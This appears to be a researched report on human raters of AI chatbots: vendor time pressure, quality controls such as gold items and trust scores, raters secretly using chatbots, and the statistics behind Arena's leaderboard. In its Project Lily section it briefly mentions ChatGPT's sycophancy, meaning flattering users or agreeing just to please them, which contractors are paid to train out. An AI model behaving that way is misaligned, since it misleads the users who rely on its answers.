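Time targets are common in this industry. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, lists average handling time among the most widely used measures of data work. In Fortune (2024), a rater in Oklahoma who labeled Google's search results described having a few minutes for each result, which was less than the job needed. The rater also spent hours without pay waiting for tasks.

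In 2025 the union Communications Workers of America tried to count such complaints for its report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. With the campaign group TechEquity, it surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. More than half of those who worked to a time estimate felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The true shares may be lower, because a union that wants to organise these workers is likely to reach the discontented ones first. Scale AI reported in *Scale and Remotasks*, published in September 2023, that nearly 75% of more than 5,000 workers on Remotasks rated their satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5. Both surveys could be accurate, because someone may like flexible work and still have too little time for each task. Neither survey measured how often the workers' judgements were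 right.

Contractors have made some of the same complaints more recently. For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, Bitter (2026) interviewed four people who worked for Uber's new AI-training business, three of them on Google projects. They described a lack of training, sudden changes and chaotic scheduling, though they earned more than in previous similar jobs. Uber and Google did not respond to requests for comment.

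### GlobalLogic and the rule against skipping

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, supplied many of the raters for Gemini. Some were humanities academics with doctorates. One worker put the load at close to a thousand tasks a day in written testimony that seven others signed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, said that her team of four completed 12,000 tasks in four days. If each of them worked eight hours a day, they averaged 38 seconds per task. Tasks differ in size, but 38 seconds is not enough to check a claim about history. GlobalLogic's executives did not respond to the newspaper's interview request.

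Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to rate it, for instance in coding or mathematics. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, Google then had GlobalLogic remove that option. The new instruction was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the subject. One contractor asked whether the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better. Raters could still skip a task if a large part of it was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

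A Google spokesperson replied that the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were supposed to judge only what they understood. Someone who knows no chemistry can still report that a table is unreadable. Google also said that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work.

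This defence depends on what Google does with the notes. Suppose ten raters compare two answers about tenancy law. Two know the law and pick the correct answer, while the other eight guess and split evenly. The vote is six to four, which makes the answers look close in quality. If the eight could skip, the vote would be two to none, and Google would see that it needed more raters who know the law. The notes could serve the same purpose, but only if someone reads them and excludes the eight raters' accuracy scores, and Google has not said whether anyone does.

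Combining ratings helps when the mistakes are random. Suppose informed raters prefer the new version of a chatbot to the old one 60% of the time, and 30% of all raters are guessing. The new version then wins 57% of the votes instead of 60%, and Google still reaches the right conclusion. Now suppose that those 30% always choose the more confident answer instead, and that the old version always gives it. The new version's share falls to 42% and it loses. The second case is a real danger, because people rating answers outside their field probably do rely on confidence and polish, since they have little else to judge by.

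In the months after the change, GlobalLogic made it harder for raters to consult each other. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that the company banned use of its social channels during working hours, shortly after union members used them to send out a pay survey. It also forbade content moderators to ask each other too many questions, although it expected them to be 97% accurate. Moderation has clearer rules than comparing chatbot answers, but 97% is still very high, given that OpenAI's carefully chosen raters agreed on only 73% of comparisons. A moderator under such a target has a reason to predict the checker's decision, even when the checker is wrong. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that Hitachi, the workers' employer, was responsible for their conditions.

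The evidence about these conditions is good. Reporters saw the deadlines in documents and read the wording of the skipping rule, and workers at several firms independently described similar pressure. The effect on quality is only alleged, because nobody has published an error rate for these raters or shown that they caused a particular fault in Bard or Gemini. Google could measure the effect fairly cheaply by giving the same answers to two groups of raters, one with three minutes and the other with fifteen, and asking specialists which group was right more often.

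### Tests, gold items and reviewers

Vendors' first standard defence against bad work is to check who is doing it, because the person who passes a qualification test may not be the one who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier and Remotasks, in which the owner of an American or European account hires someone in a poorer country to do the tasks and splits the pay with them.

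Scale AI now advertises "verified domain experts", and its checks on Outlier have become intrusive enough to draw legal complaints. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with European regulators, alleging that up to 19 trackers record Outlier workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside firm. Scale rejects the allegations and says it discloses its practices and workers agree to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). No regulator has found wrongdoing. Such checks may well catch someone using a rented account, but they can't confirm that a worker has expertise in a subject such as law.

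Gold items are hidden tasks with known answers that test a rater's work directly, and the vendor removes raters who get too many wrong. Suppose a rater must get at least eight of ten gold items right, and each offers two possible answers. Random guessing can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Of these, 45 contain eight right answers, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten, so a rater who guesses has a 56 in 1,024 chance of passing, or about 5.5%.

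That sounds low, but if 800 spammers took this test by guessing, about 44 of them would pass. A spammer who can open five accounts has roughly a one in four chance of getting at least one through. The test also fails good people. A rater who is right 84% of the time, as OpenAI's may have been, misses the pass mark about a fifth of the time. A longer test separates the two much better:

| Kind of rater | Passes with 8 of 10 right | Passes with 28 of 40 right |
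|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Right 84% of the time | 79% | 99% |
| Honest, but shares the test author's taste only 60% of the time | 17% | 13% |

The last row shows the effect of gold items with no single right answer. Suppose the vendor marks the short answer to the tenant as correct, but 40% of sensible people prefer the long one. If every gold item is like this, most honest raters fail, and even more fail a longer test. Those who pass tend to share the test writer's taste, so their later agreement is weaker evidence of quality, as with OpenAI's screening test. Gold items should therefore cover only points with a checkable answer, such as a legal deadline, even when the ordinary tasks are mostly about preference.

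Gold items also stop working once raters recognise them. An item may come up twice or look too easy, or raters may share the answers in a chat group. A spammer who knows all the gold items can score 100% on them and guess on everything else. The vendor therefore has to keep writing new ones that look like ordinary work, and someone who knows the subject has to check each answer. Easy gold items are cheap to produce, but they catch only people who aren't reading, so a careful rater who knows no chemistry can pass them all and still approve a wrong dose.

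Another defence is to have several people rate each item, but this helps less when spammers are common. Suppose two honest raters are each right 84% of the time and a third rater guesses. When the honest raters agree, they outvote the guesser. When they disagree, the guesser decides at random. Overall, the majority is right 84% of the time, so the buyer pays for three ratings and gets the accuracy of one honest rater.

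Trust scores are meant to fix this. The vendor gives each rater a score based on the qualification test and updates it after every gold item, and often after every vote, depending on whether it matches the other raters' votes. Votes from raters with high scores count for more. If the mistakes are independent, the right weight follows from the odds that a rater is correct. A rater who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Raters who are right 60% of the time have odds of 1.5 to 1 each, and five of them together have odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the 90% rater's vote should outweigh all five of theirs.

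An accurate rater can get a low score, though, when scores depend on agreement with colleagues. If a lawyer works with nine people who share a false belief about deposits, the lawyer's score falls each time the subject comes up. The score is also tied to an account, so anyone who rents the account gets the score with it.

The last defence is human review, often in several layers. In the earlier example, with 30% spam and a first reviewer who catches 80% of it, about 8% of what remains is spam. A second reviewer who independently catches 80% of the rest cuts that to less than 2%. If both reviewers rely on the same detection program, they may miss the same spam, which would leave the share near 8%. Reviewers must also be good at the job and willing to do it. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, raters wrote that colleagues were turning down jobs as reviewers and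 editors because the pay was no better. In the raters' own survey, 70% of those who had been promoted got no raise with the promotion.

### Finding the good raters without an answer key

Gold items are expensive, and most commercial ratings have no known answer to compare them with. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the true answers and the raters' error rates together, using only the ratings. The method starts with a rough guess at the answers and uses it to estimate how often each rater is wrong. It then uses those rates to weight the raters' votes and estimate the answers again, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

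Suppose three raters, Ana, Ben and Carl, each compare the same 100 pairs of answers. They all agree on 44 pairs. Carl disagrees with the other two on 30, Ben on 14 and Ana on 12.

The method first treats the majority's choice as correct. On that basis Ana is right on 88 pairs, Ben on 86 and Carl on 70. It then uses these rates to reconsider each pair. Take the 12 pairs on which Ben and Carl outvoted Ana. Ben's odds of being right are 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1, Carl's are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, and Ana's are 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. If either answer was equally likely to be better at the start, the odds in favour of the majority are

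(6.1 × 2.3) / 7.3 ≈ 1.95

The majority's answer on these pairs now has a probability of about 66% of being correct, instead of being treated as certain. The method then recalculates each rater's accuracy, counting each such pair as 0.66 of a correct answer for Ben and Carl and 0.34 for Ana. The new accuracy rates change the probabilities, which change the rates again. After many rounds the estimates settle at 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Carl.

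| How the three voted | Pairs | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 44 | 99% | 98% |
| Ana and Ben against Carl | 30 | 95% | 96% |
| Ana and Carl against Ben | 14 | 74% | 77% |
| Ben and Carl against Ana | 12 | 66% | 40% |

By the end of this small example, the method always picks Ana's choice, even when the other two outvote her. If its assumptions hold, it gets 90% of the pairs right, compared with 87.6% for a simple majority. The buyer would have done just as well hiring only Ana, but could not have known that without the other two.

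This version gives each rater one accuracy rate. The full method uses a separate error rate for each kind of true answer, so it handles lazy raters well. A rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer is right only when that answer is better. The method detects this pattern and gives the rater's votes no weight.

However, the method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, and its estimates are badly wrong when they don't. Suppose Ana is a tenancy lawyer who gets all 100 pairs right. Ben and Carl both believe the same false rule about deposits, which makes them choose the same wrong answer on 20 pairs. Each also makes five mistakes alone, so each is right on 75. Ben and Carl therefore agree with each other on 90 pairs, while Ana agrees with each of them on only 75. The method estimates that Ben and Carl are right 95% of the time and Ana 78%. On the 20 pairs that only Ana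 gets right, it calculates a probability of about 99% that she is wrong.

The same thing could happen with spam. If many accounts paste in answers from the same chatbot, they will agree with each other very often, and the method may treat them as the project's best raters. The method also assumes that every pair has one true answer, so it treats legitimate disagreement as error. A rater who honestly prefers long answers when most colleagues prefer short ones gets a high error rate.

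A vendor can protect itself by combining the method with gold items, which are pairs that a specialist has settled. The vendor fixes the specialist's answers in the calculation, so that Ben's and Carl's shared mistakes count against them. The best pairs to send to the specialist are probably those on which one rater repeatedly disagrees with all the others, because the votes alone can't show whether that rater is careless or the only one who knows the law.

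## OpenAI's contractors and the use of AI to do the rating

Chatbot-written submissions also appeared outside Bulba Experts. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that vendors working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI in their work. OpenAI was paying for these contractors' own judgement to improve ChatGPT.

### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses internal documents and an interview to describe a project in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several answers that ChatGPT generated.

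The summary is a sensible addition because it can show why raters disagree. If one rater thinks the tenant with the faded paint wants to know the law and another thinks the tenant wants a letter to send to the landlord, they will probably prefer different answers.

Under the instructions, an excellent answer understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users or agree just to please them) and not to present itself as a person. Warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate. A warm reply to a tenant who is sure they are right can easily become one that tells them they are. A chatbot is a poor judge of the difference because it may have the same sycophantic habit that OpenAI is paying people to notice.

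Raters do not see usernames, and before they see a conversation, OpenAI runs it through Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss some details and remove too many others, especially in short texts. If a tenant asks about a legal deadline and the filter removes the name of their city, the rater can't check the deadline and may think that a correct answer made up the city's rules. Some tasks include a summary of what the user has previously asked ChatGPT, which may mention where the user lives, so raters know much more about some users than about others.

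### The dismissals

Three contractors on OpenAI projects spoke anonymously to Cox (2026) for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. According to an internal document, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid both contractors and the reviewers who check their work from using AI. Reviewers may not even use Grammarly or AI translation to write a comment.

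Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for breaking the rule, and one said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

The document also tells OpenAI's reviewers not to use AI detectors, such as the one Scale AI recommended for Bulba Experts, because they are unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work, not a single clue.

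Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes experts when it confirms that they have used AI. In the statement, Mercor did not explain how it confirms AI use. Cox's contractors did not specify whether their dismissed colleagues had used AI for the ratings or only to write the critiques, but Futurism reported that a Mercor spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate the output of AI models.

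A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too.

The harm a saboteur can do depends on how many people rate each item. If five people compare the same two answers, the other four will usually outvote the saboteur. Most of OpenAI's training comparisons in 2022 had only one rater each, so a bad rating would stand. Across a whole project, deliberate sabotage does twice as much damage as guessing. If honest raters pick the better answer 84% of the time and the other 5% of raters guess, the share of correct ratings falls to 82.3%. It falls to 80.6% if that 5% instead choose whichever answer they think is worse. Constant sabotage is easy to notice because the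 saboteur gets fewer gold items (test comparisons with known answers) right than someone who guesses.

All this comes from a handful of anonymous people, and it doesn't show what share of the contractors used AI. "Tons" in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 20%, and the dismissals don't include anyone the reviewers missed.

### How many raters use AI

The available estimates of how often workers use AI come from research on online crowd workers, whose tasks are usually shorter and worse paid than Mercor's. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had 44 MTurk workers summarise medical research abstracts in June 2023. They trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and estimated that workers had used AI for 33 to 46% of the 46 summaries.

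A month later Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same kind of task to 168 people on Prolific and again estimated that about a third used AI. In a second experiment with 720 people, asking them directly not to use AI and showing the text as an image cut estimated AI use from 28% to 16%. The AI summaries retained more of the essential keywords than the human ones (40% against 31%) but were more alike.

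These rates are high partly because the researchers chose summarising, which is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Raters who only click on the better of two answers have less work to avoid by using a chatbot, but writing a critique of each answer is more like summarising.

Asking people whether they use AI gives unreliable results. In the Prolific experiment, 31 workers showed very strong signs of AI use, but only 11 of them admitted it. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of German Prolific users said they used AI to generate responses or choose among options. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third reported using AI for some of their survey work. That survey asked about open-ended questions, where a chatbot saves more effort.

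The best evidence comes from records of what workers did. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly with 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, but they used it for only 1% of submissions overall, and that rate did not rise over the three years. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% admitted ever using AI on a study. The 68% figure is higher partly because the 408 were all regular ChatGPT users and averaged more than 1,700 submissions each, so they had many more chances to use it.

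About half of the assisted submissions, or roughly one in 200 of all submissions, contained AI help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer. That is reassuring for buyers of Prolific ratings, but vendors such as Mercor may have a higher rate. Workers in the study were more likely to use ChatGPT for longer and better-paid tasks, and Mercor's tasks are often both. The study's data also covered only ChatGPT, while about three quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services as well. On the other hand, Mercor's contractors can lose their jobs, while Prolific workers had little to fear. The researchers who ran the Prolific studies approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

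A rater could also hand the whole job to an AI agent, a program that reads and completes a survey with little or no human help. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested for agents on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on MTurk, where Anthropic had recruited most of its raters in 2022. Of the people whom the researchers watched in person, 2.4% failed, and Prolific's 6%, based on 200 respondents, is not clearly higher. Some who failed were probably people who had pasted text or looked up answers. The tests may also miss people who take only some of their answers from a chatbot.

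Prolific reports even lower figures. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, wrote that the company had tested 5,200 participants on ten platforms and found agents in at most 1% of responses everywhere except MTurk. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had built an agent that could pass as a survey respondent, objected in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that Prolific has a financial stake in the result. Outsiders also can't verify the result, because Prolific hasn't let them examine its detection program. The objection is fair, but the independent study also found Prolific did much better than MTurk.

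### How checks catch honest raters

A vendor that looks for AI use has to decide whom to believe. Suppose that 100 of a project's 1,000 raters use AI, and that a check catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest raters. The check flags 80 AI users and 45 honest people, so 36% of the 125 raters it flags are innocent. The result depends heavily on how common AI use is:

| Raters who use AI, out of 1,000 | AI users flagged | AI users missed | Honest raters flagged | Share of flagged raters who are innocent |
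|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | about 50 | 86% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 36% |
| 300 | 240 | 60 | 35 | 13% |

By the same arithmetic, if AI is used in only 1% of submissions, the rate Sehgal and colleagues observed, most of the individual submissions this check flags were done without AI.

Repeated checks make wrongful dismissals more likely if one flag is enough to dismiss a rater. An honest rater who faces a 5% risk of a false alarm on each of 20 tasks has a 64% chance of at least one. Requiring two independent checks to agree greatly reduces the risk. With 100 AI users among 1,000 raters, two such checks would both flag about 64 of the AI users and only two honest raters. But two reviewers who both distrust very polished English are not independent, because they will suspect the same people.

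Many buyers rely on impressions to spot AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses, most often through the writing style or unusually fast work, and 17 of those 44 had rejected submissions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

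To measure how often its tests for AI use wrongly flag people, a vendor has to try them on people it knows are working without AI. Zhang and colleagues did this in their study of the seven platforms. They tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and discarded some of the tests because more than 16% of the people failed them. A vendor that skipped this step could have mistaken those failures for widespread AI use.

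Looking at a worker's whole record is also more promising than judging one task at a time, because a few workers account for most of the AI use. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 21 of the 408 workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Without those workers, 0.4% of submissions would have been AI-assisted instead of 1%.

### When raters share a model's mistakes

A developer pays for human ratings partly because people make different mistakes from its chatbot. If the chatbot wrongly states that landlords have 60 days to return a deposit, a rater who looks up the law can mark the answer down. If the rater asks the same chatbot which answer is better, it will probably pick the 60-day answer, and the developer will take the rating as human confirmation that the answer is correct.

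Asking a different company's chatbot reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) had 416 raters and two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, judge almost 4,000 items with known answers. The two models' mistakes had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean that they always erred on the same items. The correlation between people's mistakes and the models' was 0.41. A human who does the rating themselves therefore adds more new information than a second model.

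Copying from a chatbot can also make ratings less accurate while raising agreement between raters, which buyers commonly use to check quality. If three independent raters are each right 84% of the time, any two agree 73% of the time, and the majority is right 93% of the time. If two of them instead copy from one chatbot that is also right 84% of the time, they always agree with each other and outvote the third rater when he or she disagrees. Average agreement rises to 82%, but the majority is right only 84% of the time.

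Human labels can shift toward a model's even when raters don't copy them blindly. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people on Prolific to label the themes in quotations, including 200 quotations from community conversations about vaccination in New York. Some raters saw GPT-4's suggested labels and could accept or reject them. All five raters of a quotation agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and with 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen.

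The researchers then used the raters' majority labels as an answer key to test GPT-4. Its F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra labels. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases, so the higher score came entirely from the effect of its suggestions on the raters. The score of Llama, a model from Meta, rose by a similar amount when raters saw Llama's suggestions.

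The themes were open to interpretation, so some raters may have accepted a suggestion because they found it reasonable. Both crowd workers and experts do this. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 44% to 72% once they could see its suggestions.

### When AI help improves ratings

Openly assisted rating can still be better than unaided rating. The strongest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which Prolific raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. A majority vote of unaided raters was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest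 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with these difficult sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and did not lower it on sentences the AI had misjudged. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they followed it too often and did worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong. The combined system, using votes from raters who saw only the evidence, reached 91.3% accuracy.

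After the raters had practised, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer gave them a significant advantage on the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

Later results are less encouraging about people's ability to correct an AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two best suggestions for questions on which it had little confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%, and people improved mainly by adopting its correct suggestions. In the larger study by Shi and colleagues, groups of three unaided raters were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while groups that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on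 20.6%. The assisted groups did better than the unaided ones on items that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy was similar, at 61.7% with help and 62.5% without. The study did not separate the effect of the help from other differences between the groups, but both kinds of help it tested showed the same pattern.

A buyer who wants many correct labels may accept this trade-off, but one who wants people to find a model's mistakes should not. Buyers can make that choice only if they are told that raters had AI help. Google DeepMind's researchers controlled what the AI showed raters and compared assisted raters with unaided ones, so they could see that the help had become harmful. When raters secretly use a chatbot, the buyer doesn't know which ratings it influenced or whether it was the model under test. The buyer also pays an expert's rate for an opinion that a model grader could have provided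 for much less.

A vendor that allows AI could ask raters to record their own choice before showing them search results or quotations. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on an AI's advice less when they had to decide before seeing it. If the vendor keeps raters' first and final choices, the buyer can have a specialist judge a sample of the pairs on which raters changed their minds and see whether the AI corrected more mistakes than it caused.

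## Arena: how public votes become a ranking, and how stable the ranking is

Arena doesn't pay its raters, so they have little reason to let a chatbot do the work for them. Visitors ask a question of their own, read answers from two unnamed models, and can continue the conversation with both before voting. They can choose either model, declare a tie, or reject both answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site picks the pair and hides the names until the visitor has voted. Arena's *FAQ* says that later votes on the same pair don't count towards the ranking.

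### From university project to vendor

Researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego launched the site in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that by January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast more than 240,000 votes on some 50 models. The researchers wanted a constant supply of new questions because a model may already have seen a fixed benchmark's questions in training. They asked voters to compare answers rather than score them, because people use scoring scales differently. They also filtered out conversations that named a model or its developer, because those names would have spoiled the blind test.

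The project became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena, that sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. This service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In July 2026 Arena also began to rank models with reward models built on its visitors' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. If visitors overrate long answers, these reward models probably will too.

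Some of Arena's customers make the models it ranks. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* reports more than 300 tests on unreleased models and warns that even the appearance of bias could lose Arena the public's trust. Blind voting makes it hard to sell a higher rank outright, but Arena also decides how often to show each model and which scores to publish. Those decisions led to a public dispute in 2025.

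### Turning votes into scores

A model's plain win rate depends on its opponents, and a mediocre model can win most of its votes against bad ones. Arena corrects for this with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each chatbot gets a score R, and the chance that a visitor prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

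P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The 400 comes from the Elo rating system used in chess. If A leads B by 40 points, A's chance of winning a decisive vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.1)), or about 55.7%. A 5-point lead gives A a chance of about 50.7%.

Leads add up, so if A leads B by 40 points and B leads C by 40, then A leads C by 80. A should then win 61.3% of the votes between A and C, even if voters have never compared the two. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without testing every pair. The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model. If A is better at law and C at programming, their ranking depends on what visitors ask.

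A computer finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. With these scores, each model has won exactly as many votes as the formula predicts from the opponents it faced. If a model has won 620 votes and the formula predicts 600, its score is too low. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score changes none of them. Arena therefore fixed the scale by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*).

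Arena counted a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls their scores together. If 30% of the votes are ties, a model with a 40-point lead has won about 58% of the remaining votes. Arena also shows some pairs of models more often than others, and says it reweights the votes so that this does not bias the scores.

### How many votes a lead needs

Suppose two equally good models meet n times and nobody votes for a tie. Chance alone will usually keep each model's share within 0.98/√n of one half, and a larger gap will appear only one time in twenty. A lead is distinguishable from a tie at the 95% level once it exceeds that margin. For a 40-point lead, the excess over one half is 0.0573, so

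n = (0.98 / 0.0573)² ≈ 300

The number of votes grows with the square of the precision needed, so small leads are very expensive to confirm:

| Lead in points | Share of decisive votes | Votes needed to tell it from a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |
| 40 | 55.7% | 300 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic. With 300 votes, a real 40-point lead passes the test only about half the time, because the better model may by chance win fewer votes than expected. Raising that to 80% takes about twice as many votes. If two models are compared only through a third model of similar strength, matching the precision of a direct comparison takes about four times as many votes in total.

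Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. One way to calculate it is to draw randomly from the recorded votes, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recalculate the scores. After many rounds, the middle 95% of a model's recalculated scores forms its interval. Chiang and colleagues compared this method with a direct formula and chose the formula because its intervals were narrower in large samples.

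In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1,507 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505, plus or minus 4, from 72,099 votes, according to 凤凰网. If the two errors are independent, Fable's 2-point lead has a margin of √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 points, so Fable could be anywhere from about 4 points behind to 8 points ahead. In late November the models ranked seventh to tenth were within 2 points of each other, 凤凰网 reported.

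Arena used to rank a model at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so models with overlapping intervals often shared a rank. It now gives each model a unique "raw rank" based on its score, along with a "rank spread" from the best to the worst place it could plausibly hold. The spread is more useful for most readers, but news reports tend to give only the rank.

Arena's confidence intervals account only for random variation in which votes were collected. They don't account for differences between voters and other users, a concern that Prolific's HUMAINE study addresses, or for factual errors that voters miss, which Arena's own fact-checking and an audit by Surge AI have examined.

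### Two votes out of 57,477

When the top models have nearly equal scores, a few votes can decide which ranks first. Huang and colleagues took a public dataset of 57,477 Arena votes and estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the top models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the dataset, swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

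In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. A vote moves a score in proportion to how surprising the result is, so upsets like these matter more than ordinary results. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it.

Still, removing two upsets changes a score very little, adding roughly 0.3 points for a model with 5,000 votes. The two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost exactly level, and a reader who looked at their confidence intervals should already have treated them as tied. When Huang and colleagues used Arena's interval-based ranks instead, they had to remove 29 votes to change which models shared first place, which is still only 0.05% of the votes in the file.

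When 1% of the votes were removed at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The ranking is therefore fairly stable if votes go missing by chance, but very fragile if someone knows exactly which ones to remove. In a dataset of 109,892 NBA basketball games, removing only 17 selected games changed the top team, which suggests that the fragility comes mainly from close competition rather than anything peculiar to chatbots.

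The most stable ranking that Huang and colleagues tested was MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its top model required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the questions. They may be right, but MT-bench also had only six models, which makes a near tie for first place less likely.

The result means that first place on its own was very weak evidence that one version of GPT-4 was better than the other. It doesn't mean that the votes were fraudulent or that a model in 40th place might really be the best. People can manipulate a public vote, though, and Arena tries to prevent this with bot detection and limits on voting.

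### Adjusting for length and formatting

Visitors may prefer an answer because it is long and neatly laid out. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced "style control", which adjusts for four features of an answer: its length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + S) / 400))

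S is the advantage, in points, that A gets from its style. The computer estimates the value of each style feature and the models' scores together. This works because the same model writes long answers to some questions and short answers to others. Suppose A leads B by 40 points before the adjustment, and 30 of those points come from A's longer answers. A's adjusted lead is 10 points, so it should win about 51.4% of the votes when the two models' answers are similar in style.

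According to Arena, the adjustment moved two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, below most of the leading ones and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B substantially. On a set of harder questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

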